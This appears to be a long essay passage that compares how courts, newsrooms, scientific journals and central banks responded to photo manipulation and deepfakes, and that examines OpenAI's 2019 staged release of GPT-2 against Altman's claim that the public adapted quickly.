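Both methods survive in the Federal Rules of Evidence, which have governed US federal courts since 1975. Rule 901 lets a party authenticate an exhibit through a witness with knowledge of it or through evidence about the process that produced it. The bar is low because the judge asks only whether a reasonable person could find the item genuine, leaving the jury to decide whether it is. *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, points out that the system depends on an unstated assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine recordings from synthetic ones,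 or at least know when they can't.

Deepfakes make both methods less reliable. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 federal case in Virginia, the defendant said the voice on a recorded telephone call was a deepfake. The court accepted the recording because a person who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts rule changes for the federal judiciary, objected in a 2026 memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules that deepfakes are a problem precisely because they fool people who know the voice.

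Authenticating evidence by the process that produced it also has critics. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines a proposal to abolish that provision on the ground that it confuses whether a record is authentic with whether it is reliable. Capra warned that abolition could cause trouble for simple, undisputed machine-made evidence.

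### Claims of fakery in court

Most of the recent disputes in Capra's memo concern recordings that one party called fake with little evidence. A man suing a Las Vegas casino argued that a 2.44-second jolt in its surveillance video showed that speech had been inserted. The court rejected the claim only after the casino's side supplied a forensic report, the police supplied a sworn declaration, and the judge reviewed the footage. In an Iowa sexual abuse case, the defendant said that a video of the act might be a deepfake. The appeals court dismissed this as conjecture, but he had been free to make the argument to the jury. Both men were trying to use the possibility of fakery to cast doubt on real recordings, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

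New York's highest court has been more receptive to claims that a video may be fake. Its majority wrote that deepfakes had made matching a video's details to what someone had observed "a more suspect form of authentication." Two judges dissented. One objected that the ruling rested on speculation, since the only ground for suspecting a deepfake was that a person in the case had some technical skill. The other asked how anyone could now disprove an unfounded accusation of fakery.

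Proven fakes have reached courts as well. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), a California judge found that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-generated videos of a witness, and threw out their case. The videos were poor fakes, with a flat voice and lips that didn't match the words. The judge remained suspicious of the plaintiffs' other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them.

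### A rule held in reserve

The Advisory Committee has been working on AI evidence since 2023 and has drafted two rules. Rule 707 covers evidence that everyone agrees a machine produced, such as an AI system's opinion that a doctor missed a diagnosis. If no expert testifies, the output would have to pass the same reliability test as an expert's opinion. Rule 901(c) covers deepfakes. A party who calls an exhibit an AI fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it does, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic.

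The explanatory note to the draft departs from the nineteenth-century solution. It says a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough at the second step, because such a witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing. The note also relies on existing rules to stop lawyers from arguing that no recording can be trusted. As an example, it cites a 2019 decision in which a federal appeals court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message. Nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case, an objection that would also have applied to Barnum's ghost photograph.

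*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight signs that a challenger might present at the first step, which Capra has proposed adding to the note. They include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held the file, and the absence of the original. A person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the recording. Checks for the others remain useful even when fakes start to look perfect, though they favor whoever controls the original file and its history.

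Neither rule is in force. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee received more than 70 written comments. Some commenters called the rule premature, while civil liberties groups and the New York City Bar Association wrote that courts already faced the problem. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft and put off a decision until it had consulted technical experts.

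The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules never published Rule 901(c). In 2025, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, it chose to keep the text ready for quick use if problems arose. The committee's reason, according to its May 2026 report, was that few courts had yet had to deal with deepfakes. In a January 2026 survey of federal judges, 15 of the 931 who replied said a litigant had challenged a recording or image in front of them as a deepfake.

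That number is a weak reason to wait. Fewer than half of the judges replied, the survey did not cover state courts, and it could not count fakes that nobody challenged. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings helped produce a federal indictment, which prosecutors later dropped. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings, but the committee learned of the case only because one judge mentioned it in the survey.

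On October 15, 2026, the committee met in Boston and heard from the experts. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell recent models' output from authentic material. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* nevertheless describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

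Warnings were enough to get the committee to start drafting a rule, but it has not adopted one yet because it wants to see cases first. Having a finished text ready saves time, but the rule would still need public comment and approval by several bodies, including the Supreme Court. An uncontroversial change to another evidence rule, on the use of old convictions against witnesses, took eleven months just to get from permission to publish to the committee's recommendation of final approval.

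Canada has moved faster by taking a more modest approach. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, October 2026) describes new, non-binding guidance that explains to judges how existing law applies to synthetic evidence. The guidance advises them neither to accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor to dismiss it without consideration.

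### The five dates

| | Photographs in the US press | Photographs in US courts | Deepfakes in US courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide availability | 1850s among professionals; direct printing from the 1880s | 1850s among professionals | 2018, with free face-swapping software |
| First documented deception | By 1884 | Not established | By 2025 |
| First written norm | Not established; unwritten norm from the late 1890s | Later nineteenth century, in judges' rulings | Federal draft only |
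| First routine check | Not established | Same rulings, which required a witness | General check under Rule 901, since 1975 |
| First binding rule | None specific to faked pictures; fraud law is older | Same rulings; federal code in 1975 | No specific federal rule by late 2026 |

In the press, a norm emerged about 40 years after faked photographs became widely possible, counting from the composites of the 1850s, or about 15 years counting from halftone printing. Either figure could be several decades longer if the norm was established only once the composographs had disappeared. None of these lags fits Altman's "pretty quickly", though people can become aware of fakes long before a norm develops.

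Courts look much quicker to build defenses because a judge's ruling is written down, it binds the parties, and later judges can apply it to every exhibit of the same kind. Whether courts have been quick to defend against deepfakes depends on what counts as a defense. The general rule on authentication was in place 43 years before face-swapping software became free, but eight years after that, there is still no federal rule specific to deepfakes.

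### Where the comparison breaks down

Appert needed actors, a studio, portraits of his victims and skill with a brush. According to the committee's draft note, any member of the public can now make a deepfake with little effort or expense. Sensity, a fraud-detection firm, found 85,047 deepfake videos online in December 2020, and the total had been doubling about every six months.

The number of people who can make fakes matters even more for an argument about norms. News photographers could lose work if colleagues called them fakers, and one editor could keep a picture from all of a paper's readers by refusing it. An anonymous person with a laptop has no professional reputation to protect and needs no editor. Professional norms can still help readers decide which publishers to trust, but only if readers know where a clip came from.

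Part of Habgood-Coote's reassurance is also out of date. In 2023 he pointed out that deepfakes required large collections of images, computing power and often a skilled impersonator, and that the previous year's fake videos of Presidents Zelensky and Putin were not remotely believable. The technology Norder described in testimony in Boston is very different. The argument about norms doesn't require fakes to be crude, but it does require time for norms to form, and video generators would go through many generations in 15 years.

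The choice of cases may also skew the conclusion. Historians know about Mumler because someone prosecuted him and about the Loch Ness toy because someone confessed. Fakes that nobody exposed are missing from the record, so the losses may have been larger than they look. American newspapers also eventually developed a norm, whereas Soviet newspapers were still retouching photographs in 1940. Someone who began with the Soviet press might conclude that societies do not adapt at all.

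## Digital retouching in newsrooms and scientific journals since 1982

Altman told the senators that people quickly learned that images might be Photoshopped. Newsrooms and scientific journals left records of how they responded to edited pictures, which can be used to date the learning he described. Those dates begin in 1982, eight years before Photoshop went on sale.

### The Giza pyramids and the first digital codes

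In the early 1980s, magazines and newspapers began to buy machines that digitized photographs so that an operator could move or copy parts of them on a screen. According to Museum of Hoaxes' *The Case of the Moving Pyramids*, the most popular ones came from Scitex America. They were very expensive, but they made altering a picture far easier than in a darkroom.

For its February 1982 cover, *National Geographic* moved the pyramids at Giza closer together so that a horizontal photograph of them, with a camel train in front, would fit the vertical page. Readers learned of the change because the photographer, Gordon Gahan, complained. According to the Bronx Documentary Center, the editor, Wilbur Garrett, told *The New York Times* two years later that he still did not consider it a falsification. The magazine has since reversed its position. In *How We Spot Altered Pictures*, Goldberg (2016)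 called the outcry deserved and wrote that altering a photo is never acceptable at the magazine.

Newspapers were also experimenting. According to Lasica's *Photographs that lie*, an editor at New Jersey's *Asbury Park Press* removed a man from the middle of a news photo and filled in the gap.

Photoshop brought digital retouching to desktop computers. Thomas Knoll, a doctoral student in Michigan, wrote it with his brother John, who worked in film effects. Adobe released it for the Macintosh in February 1990.

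The news agency AP issued a written policy on electronic picture handling the same year, 1990, which Consumer Reports' *Photo Manipulation Policies* (2013) reprints with 37 others. Staff could crop a picture, remove dust and scratches, and lighten or darken areas as darkroom printers always had, but they could never change its content. The National Press Photographers Association, the main body for US news photographers, approved a statement on digital manipulation in November 1990 and revised it in July 1991, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*, though Poynter (2002) gives 1991 as the year of adoption. RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation* reproduces wording in which the association warned that software could now make "virtually undetectable" changes.

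Professionals had a written norm within a year of Photoshop's release, whereas their predecessors took decades to turn against faking photos in the darkroom. This is the best evidence for Altman's claim that people adapted "pretty quickly".

Newsrooms could move fast because they needed no new principle. AP wrote that the question might be new, "but the answers all come from old values". Gary Hershorn, a Reuters photo editor, later described the profession's premise similarly in CBS News' *A Short Step From Cleaning To Altering?*, saying that photographers may do on a computer only what they could acceptably do in a darkroom. Newsrooms then only had to decide which software commands matched which darkroom techniques.

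The price of Scitex machines may also have given newsrooms time to prepare. From 1982 to 1990 it limited digital retouching to a few publishers, much as a staged release would, while National Geographic's altered photo of the pyramids gave others an example to debate. But AP tied its policy to the arrival of high-speed photo transmission and digital picture handling, which suggests that new equipment in its own offices mattered at least as much as scandals elsewhere.

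Other newsrooms copied the norm, and the policy of the *Journal News* in New York repeats AP's almost word for word. By February 1999 at least seven regional papers had posted codes with rules on altered photographs. The codes differed in strictness, and the *Daily Press* in Virginia chose common sense over firm rules.

### Scandals under the rules

In June 1994 the Los Angeles police released a mug shot of O. J. Simpson, the former football star accused of two murders. *Time* gave it to the artist Matt Mahurin, who had a few hours to turn it into a cover. His computer-altered version was darker and smoother than the original. *Newsweek* put the unaltered mug shot on its own cover that week, so anyone at a newsstand could compare the two.

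AP's policy and the photographers' statement were more than three years old by then, but neither bound *Time*. In Time (1994), managing editor Jim Gaines apologized for the offense to readers who saw racism in the darkened face, but defended the alteration as art. He conceded only that readers could not tell at once that the cover was an illustration. "No single set of rules will ever cover all possible cases," he wrote. John Durniak, a former photo editor of the magazine, said in The Seattle Times' *Time Magazine Draws Fire For `Manipulated' O.J. Cover* (1994) that there could be no exceptions.

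The photographers' association put its statement into its bylaws a year later, and the Society of Professional Journalists told members in its 1996 code to label montages and photo illustrations. The labeling rule addresses the fault Gaines had admitted, but the timing alone does not show that the cover prompted the rule.

On March 31, 2003, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page picture of a British soldier directing Iraqi civilians to take cover near Basra. Staff photographer Brian Walski had combined two pictures taken moments apart to improve the composition. An employee of the *Hartford Courant*, which also ran the picture, noticed that some of the civilians appeared twice, according to the Museum of Hoaxes. The *Times* already had a policy against altering the content of news photographs, according to its *Editor's Note*, and it dismissed Walski. Poynter (2003) reported that the note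 was online by Tuesday evening, a day after the picture ran.

A year later AP bought a picture of a flood in China from a photographer it used regularly. A reader in Finland wrote that something looked wrong. When questioned, the photographer admitted that he had edited the picture to raise the water from people's knees to their waists. Santiago Lyon, AP's director of photography, tells the story in Nieman Reports' *Detecting the Truth in Photos*. He adds that AP sent out about 3,000 images a day, too many to investigate each one at length.

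Reuters also had a ban in place when it distributed two altered pictures of the war in Lebanon in August 2006. The freelancer Adnan Hajj had thickened the smoke over a bombed area by copying parts of it, and had added flares beneath an Israeli jet. A Reuters photographer in Canada alerted his editors after reading a post on the blog Little Green Footballs that questioned the smoke, according to Pinsent Masons. Reuters dropped Hajj and, as the NZ Herald reported, withdrew all 920 of his photographs.

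Reuters had made the mistake more likely by removing a check. Photographers in the war zone normally sent their pictures through the Beirut desk, but during the conflict the agency let them file directly to its global desk to save time, according to EPUK's *Reuters reveal fallout of Hajj controversy* (2007).

In January 2007 Reuters (2007) announced tighter editing procedures and a new chief photographer for the Middle East. The procedures banned copying and repair tools except to remove dust from camera sensors, limited photographers to minor edits on laptops in the field, and required a senior member of the picture desk to approve any potentially controversial image. The agency was also working with Canon on a system to detect altered digital images, a forerunner of today's provenance data.

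Three months later, the photographers' association alerted the *Toledo Blade* in Ohio to images altered by one of its staff, Allan Detrich. Detrich, a former Pulitzer finalist, had submitted nearly 80 doctored images in 14 weeks. His profession's statement on digital manipulation was by then more than 16 years old. He may have known the rule, but he had reason to think that nobody was checking.

By then some papers had begun to require checks. In its October 2005 guidelines, the *Los Angeles Times* instructed photo editors to verify the authenticity of "handout" photos, which outsiders supply. *National Geographic* now asks photographers for raw files, the unprocessed data from the camera's sensor, but it published a doctored photo from a reader in 2010. World Press Photo, which runs a leading photojournalism contest, released a code of ethics for entrants in 2015 (Marshall, 2015, *World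 Press Photo Addresses Ethics of Digital Photo Manipulation*).

### The Princess of Wales photograph

At 9 a.m. on a Sunday in March 2024, Kensington Palace posted a picture of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. She had not appeared in public since Christmas, and rumors about her health were spreading. People soon noticed that part of Princess Charlotte's sleeve did not line up with her hand. By early evening, the Associated Press (AP), Reuters, Getty and Agence France-Presse had told customers to delete the picture. It had almost 50 million views on X by the end of the day, according to AP's *Why news organizations retracted the Princess of Wales photo* (2024).

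The agencies already had the rules they needed, but their checks failed. AP withdrew the picture because it did not meet the agency's existing standards. Phil Chetwynd, AFP's news director, admitted in Good Morning America's *Kate Middleton photo fallout* that, under its own guidelines, AFP should never have validated the picture. Afterwards he told staff to be more vigilant even with trusted sources, and said the palace was no longer a trusted source.

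The NZ Herald reported that the agencies asked the palace for the original files and withdrew the photo when they got no reply. Asking for the originals would also work against far better fakes, because the test does not depend on anyone spotting a crooked sleeve, although in this case the agencies asked because they had noticed one.

### Knowing that pictures can lie

Altman's claim was about the public, and the newsroom codes are poor evidence of what readers knew. The spread of the word "Photoshopped" is a rough guide to public awareness. In 2003 the law firm Pinsent Masons explained in a news item on Walski's dismissal that the practice was "sometimes called 'Photoshopping'", and it explained the word again in a 2006 item on Hajj. So the term was in use 13 years after the program's release, but a writer for business readers still thought it needed explaining. Legal writers often explain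 things their readers already know, so this shows only that public awareness may have grown more slowly than Altman remembered.

Knowing that software could alter pictures also did not help people judge what had been changed in the royal photograph, and it led them to doubt everything in it. Hany Farid, an expert on image forensics, examined the photograph and found only minor editing, with no evidence that AI had generated it. Yet the princess's apology for the edits fed more theories. Robert Jobson, a royal commentator, described people asking how they could know that it was even her face.

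The exposures of altered news photos are weak evidence of how well ordinary viewers spot fakes. A handful of attentive people among very large audiences were enough to catch the Walski, Hajj and flood pictures. Some of the fakes were also crude. The picture editor of Britain's *Telegraph* said of Hajj's smoke that "an amateur could have done better". The flood picture was a better fake, and Lyon wrote that the forensic software of the time could not detect it.

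To measure how well people spot false pictures, someone has to know in advance which ones are false. Scientific journals have come closer to this than newsrooms because their editors can ask researchers for the original data.

### How editors find doctored figures

Many biology papers rely on a photograph called a western blot. A researcher separates the proteins in several samples along parallel lanes of a gel, transfers them to a membrane and uses antibodies to make one protein visible as a dark band in each lane. A darker band means more of the protein. The figure usually includes a second row of bands, for a protein that should be equally abundant in every sample, to show that each lane received the same amount of material.

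Someone can falsify such a figure by using one band twice under different labels. Real bands have slightly irregular edges and specks around them, so two that match in every detail almost certainly come from one photograph, even if one is flipped or rotated. A splice, where lanes from different places sit side by side, often leaves an abrupt vertical change in the background. Raising the contrast can make these joins visible.

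Software can confirm a match between two pictures by laying one over the other and subtracting the brightness of each pixel from that of the pixel beneath it. Identical areas appear black because the difference is zero.

*The Journal of Cell Biology* was the first journal to routinely check images for manipulation. It began taking manuscripts electronically in December 2001. According to Tompa's *Finding the false*, managing editor Mike Rossner started looking for manipulation after he had to reformat unusable images in one of the first electronic submissions. In September 2002, Rossner announced in *Figure manipulation* that image experts would examine the figures in every accepted paper. If the experts had concerns, the authors had to send in the original data.

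Rossner worried that reviewers were now printing manuscripts on ordinary office printers, which hid flaws that glossy photographs would have shown. He did not think that manipulation was becoming more common. Under his rule, authors could brighten a whole image but not part of it, and could not move a band from one image into another. In 2004 Rossner and the biologist Kenneth Yamada made the case at greater length in the same journal, warning that some alterations distort the data and may count as misconduct.

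Early results suggested that many authors did not know the rules. By January 2006 the journal had found that about a quarter of accepted manuscripts contained at least one figure that broke its guidelines. Most authors resolved the problem by supplying their originals, and editors found fraud in about 1% of cases.

### Twenty thousand papers

Few other journals followed, which allowed a comparison. In *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016) examined 20,621 papers that mentioned western blots, published in 40 journals from 1995 to 2014. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, inspected all of them by eye. When something seemed wrong, she adjusted the colors with her computer's picture viewer. Her two colleagues then checked each suspect figure independently, and they counted a paper only if all three agreed.

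Unjustified duplications appeared in 782 of the surveyed papers, or 3.8%. In 230 of these, the same image represented two different experiments, which could easily be an honest mistake. In 356, someone had shifted, rotated or flipped the copy. The remaining 196 showed signs of alteration within the image, such as a copied band or cell. Duplications in the last two groups are more likely to be deliberate, though the survey could not establish intent.

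The share of papers with problems stayed below 2% until 2002, jumped to 3.6% in 2003 and then remained near or above 4%. Bik and colleagues suggest several causes: editing software had become common, authors were preparing figures themselves instead of relying on professional photographers, and electronic submission made it cheaper to send in papers from abroad. Older figures also had lower resolution, which may have hidden earlier manipulation. If the increase was real, most of the problems began more than a decade after Photoshop's release, when researchers changed how they prepared and submitted figures.

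*The Journal of Cell Biology* had one problem paper among 329, compared with about a dozen expected at the average rate. The worst journal, the *International Journal of Oncology*, had 11 among 89. Bik and colleagues conclude that screening probably works. Their survey cannot prove it, because strict journals may attract careful authors and deter careless ones. Papers in some journals also contain more figures, which creates more chances for an error.

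The 3.8% probably underestimates altered figures in general. It leaves out graphs, images reused from other papers and anything the three readers missed. Some surveys of narrower fields have found much higher rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* reports image problems in 40% of papers on one type of brain hemorrhage, and cites estimates of 4% to over 25% for other groups of papers. These surveys used different samples and counting methods, so comparing them cannot show whether the problem grew.

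Journals did not always correct errors once they were found. Bik reported 781 papers to their editors. By May 2016, the editors had retracted six, corrected or promised to correct 71, and decided that four needed no action, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2016). She had heard of no action on the other 700. Some publishers had no visible policy on images 14 years after screening began at *The Journal of Cell Biology*. Nature's policy was so hard to find that the article's writer missed it until one of the publisher's editors posted a link in the comments.

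### Automated screening

Inspecting every figure by eye takes trained staff, so publishers looked for software, but the first attempts went badly. By 2008 at least two prominent journals were paying for an automated service that, in one test, caught 10 of 22 images that people had already identified as manipulated. The journals ran it on only a fraction of their papers.

Tools later improved enough to help trained staff. The American Society for Microbiology tried one called Imagetwin at all 15 of its journals from March 2023 to March 2024 (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025, *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*). The program compared the images within each accepted manuscript and checked them against a database of published images. A specialist then inspected every match and confirmed it by subtraction in Photoshop.

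Of 2,627 manuscripts screened, 410 raised concerns. The problem was duplication in 248, undisclosed splicing in 125 and uneven enhancement in 37. Authors resolved almost all the concerns by correcting or explaining the figure, and the society withdrew its acceptance of six papers.

Chaturvedi and colleagues put the duplication rate at 3.9% and conclude that it has not risen since Bik's survey, at least in their data. But they divided the 248 cases by all 6,416 accepted papers, including those without suitable images. Among the manuscripts that staff screened, the rate was 9.4%. Neither rate can be compared closely enough with Bik's to show a trend in either direction, because Imagetwin also finds images reused from earlier papers, which Bik's team did not look for.

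The trial did give publishers a financial reason to screen early. Resolving a problem before publication took staff an average of 1.5 hours, compared with up to 10 hours afterwards. The society has since made the check routine and now runs it before acceptance. *Science* announced in January 2024 that it would use a competing tool, Proofig.

### Figures that match nothing

Software that checks for copied images cannot flag an image that AI generated from scratch. AI can also alter a genuine figure without leaving the usual traces of editing.

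Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 52 real images of western blots and of tumors removed from laboratory animals. They asked the system in plain words to reverse the apparent result while keeping the background. A usable forgery took five to ten attempts on average. They then showed the real and altered images to 24 researchers with PhDs, all active peer reviewers.

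The reviewers were right 50.5% of the time, about as often as they would have been by guessing. They labeled 38.5% of the forgeries as fake, and the same share of the genuine images.

Three commercial detectors did somewhat better overall. The best had an "area under the curve" of 0.79, meaning it would score a random forgery higher than a random genuine image 79% of the time. The worst, at 0.485, was no better than guessing. An editor using even the best detector would wrongly flag many genuine images or miss many forgeries.

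The test was hard because the researchers discarded failed forgeries, gave the reviewers no training and used detectors built for general images. The results therefore do not show how often a fraudster would succeed in practice. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (February 2025) had already found general-purpose detectors inadequate. One obstacle is a shortage of suitable test material. *SciFigDetect* (2026) presents the first benchmark for detecting AI-generated scientific figures, and explains that existing benchmarks consist mostly of portraits, natural scenes and ordinary objects, which have little of the dense text and strict structure of figures. Major publishers have begun to restrict or ban AI-generated figures, but these rules are hard to enforce without a reliable way to recognize violations.

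Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the original, uncropped images with every submission. *The Journal of Cell Biology* has required them for suspect papers since 2002. This check adapts to new kinds of forgery better than a trained eye does. A forger could try to generate the originals too, but every extra file must be consistent with the rest.

### Why software refuses to copy banknotes

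Central banks faced the same tools and got manufacturers to build a defense into them. By the late 1980s color copiers could produce passable banknotes. In about 1996 central banks began printing a pattern of small circles on their notes, which many copiers detect and will not reproduce. The public learned of it in 2002, when Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out the pattern after a copier would not copy his euro notes.

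Editing software followed in October 2003, when Adobe released Photoshop CS, which would not open images of many banknotes. Users discovered the restriction themselves, and Adobe then confirmed that it had added the code at the central banks' request. In March 2004 a group of 27 central banks and note printers announced the system and said that manufacturers had adopted it voluntarily.

Banknotes were easier to protect than photographs for several reasons. A country's banknotes come from one authority, which knows every design it has issued and can print a mark on each note that machines can detect. A few companies made most color copiers and the leading editing programs. They gave up little by cooperating, because few customers have a good reason to copy money at full quality. Forgery was already a serious crime, and central banks had the motive to stop it and the standing to ask for help.

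A news photograph has none of these advantages. Anyone can take one, nobody keeps a register of all genuine scenes, and the commands that remove dust from a picture can also remove a man. The command alone doesn't show whether the user is a fashion editor or a forger.

Even for images of money, the protection has never covered every program, and free editors such as GIMP do not include it. It mostly stops casual counterfeiters, who would otherwise have been the largest group of new counterfeiters.

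### The dates compared with Altman's claim

| | News photographs | Figures in journals | Banknotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide availability | 1990, with Photoshop | 1990; electronic submission from about 2001 | Late 1980s for color copiers; 1990 for Photoshop |
| First documented deception | February 1982, on costly equipment | Not established; duplicated images in print by 2002 | Not established |
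| First written norm | 1990 | By 2002 | Counterfeiting laws, long before copiers |
| First routine check | By October 2005, for handout photos | 2002, at one journal | About 1996 in copiers; 2003 in Photoshop |
| First binding rule | None specific to edited news photos | None specific to images; general misconduct rules apply | Counterfeiting laws, long before copiers |

Newsrooms wrote a norm less than a year after Photoshop's release, but took up to 15 years to require a routine check, even for pictures from outsiders. Journals took about 12 years from Photoshop's release to adopt both a norm and a check, but only nine months from the day *The Journal of Cell Biology* began accepting electronic manuscripts. Central banks had every incentive to hurry, but took 13 years to get a check built into Photoshop.

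"Pretty quickly" therefore describes how fast professional photographers adopted written norms, but not how fast checks developed. It may also describe public awareness, though the evidence for that is thin. Altman's analogy also leaves out that photographers already had a rule they could apply to the new tool. Most scientific journals had no detailed image rules to extend and took far longer.

The case for a gradual rollout is mixed. Because equipment was expensive, newsrooms had eight years of limited exposure to digital retouching before Photoshop, and their norm was in place when the program arrived. Journals had 12 years between Photoshop's release and the electronic submission of figures, but they did little with that time. *The Journal of Cell Biology* acted when digital files reached its own office, and Reuters tightened its procedures after a public embarrassment. The timing suggests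 that both were responding to their own problems more than to advance notice.

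## GPT-2 and the image generators, 2019 to 2023

Newsrooms got an early look at digital retouching by accident, but OpenAI deliberately arranged previews of synthetic text in 2019 and synthetic images in 2022. A competitor released a comparable image generator for free before the second preview ended.

### Four sizes of GPT-2

GPT-2 can continue any opening a user types by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's announcement of February 14, 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, it could write a page or more of coherent prose. About half of its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit were reasonable, but it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

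OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading news, spam and messages impersonating others. It therefore withheld the full version and released a much smaller one, followed by larger ones.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples from all four sizes, a first analysis of detection, and larger versions for selected partners |
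| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector |

OpenAI had no such timetable in February. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" only in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes Brundage's description of a model released "incrementally, with lessons shared at each step". That description fits the months from May onward better than the first three.

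The company's full account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), lists time for the public to adapt among the aims of the staged release. In the February announcement, the company had said that the public would have to become more skeptical of text found online.

OpenAI did not fully control what the public saw. In May, Adam King launched Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could try the newly released models. That month, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington presented Grover, a similar model built to write and detect fake news. They withheld its largest versions, but Hagendorff (2019) pointed out in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* that the institute also ran a free site where visitors could generate fake news on any topic.

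### What the studies found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University worked with OpenAI to test whether readers believed GPT-2's articles. In one group, 72% judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. According to OpenAI, a person had picked out some of the better synthetic samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as GPT-2's writing.

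A later Cornell survey, with about 200 respondents for each model, compared the larger sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter version, released in May, scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the full model, since the model added little to what people could already download. That reasoning is sensible for a single release, but small increases can add up to a large one over several releases, and the score rose by 0.84 points from the May version to the full model.

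These scores also don't measure whether readers were adapting. That would have required showing articles from the same model to similar groups of readers months apart and checking whether the later group trusted the articles less. OpenAI reported no such survey.

In August, OpenAI estimated that a detector of generated text would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time in everyday use, whereas existing methods reached the low to mid-90s. The detector it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI judged this too low for the detector to work alone, and recommended combining it with human judgment, public education and information about where a text came from.

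An accuracy of 95% is not enough when synthetic articles are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 articles on a website is synthetic, and the detector classifies 95% of both kinds correctly. Out of 10,000 articles, it would rightly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so 84% of its flags would be wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, about 9% would be wrong.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI looked for actual misuse and found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no strong evidence that anyone had misused it. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

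By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, released an open recreation of the model that month. The delay therefore kept a model like GPT-2 scarce for about six months rather than nine. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, to give the AI community a test case of a complete staged release.

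### Who could have used the time

Most of the work from those nine months was research. The credibility scores and the propaganda study described a danger, and the detector was a tool that its makers did not think anyone should rely on alone. None of this protected readers unless a newspaper, website or government office used it.

One federal website was unprepared for comments written by GPT-2. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used the model to write comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid program, which provides health insurance to people on low incomes. He submitted 1,001 of them, stopped when they made up more than half of all comments, and then withdrew them. People he asked to distinguish them from human comments did no better than chance.

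OpenAI's choice of partners may help explain why the studies did so little for institutions. The four it named in August were Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. They were well placed to study bias, persuasion and detection, but none had to check text on a newsroom's deadlines or screen the messages sent to a government office.

A Stanford University report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), proposed that a neutral "staged release board", rather than developers, decide who gets early access. The aim was for testers to cover a wider range of uses and not have to fear losing access after unflattering results. Such a board could include the institutions that must deal with fakes, though they would still need staff and money to build defenses.

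The clearest change in behavior was among AI developers. Hugging Face, the Allen Institute and the University of Washington adopted similar staged releases, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. The Partnership on AI, an industry and research group, began work on norms for publishing risky research. These norms govern who can get a model, so they don't count as adaptation.

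### Publicity, delay or rehearsal

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some called its decision to withhold the model a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post on fast.ai, gave a more careful argument for release. It pointed out that OpenAI's argument depended on scale, because the worry was that the larger model could do serious harm before the wider community had time to consider it. OpenAI itself was not sure the decision was right.

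Cohen made a more practical objection. He argued that the delay slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's tests partly support him, since detectors became more accurate and robust when trained on text from larger models. But researchers did not need the full model to get that text, because OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each model and setting in May.

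In 2019, critics also cited Photoshop to argue that OpenAI should publish the whole model at once. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Altman later cited Photoshop in favor of gradual release. Both sides could use the precedent because nobody had staged Photoshop's release.

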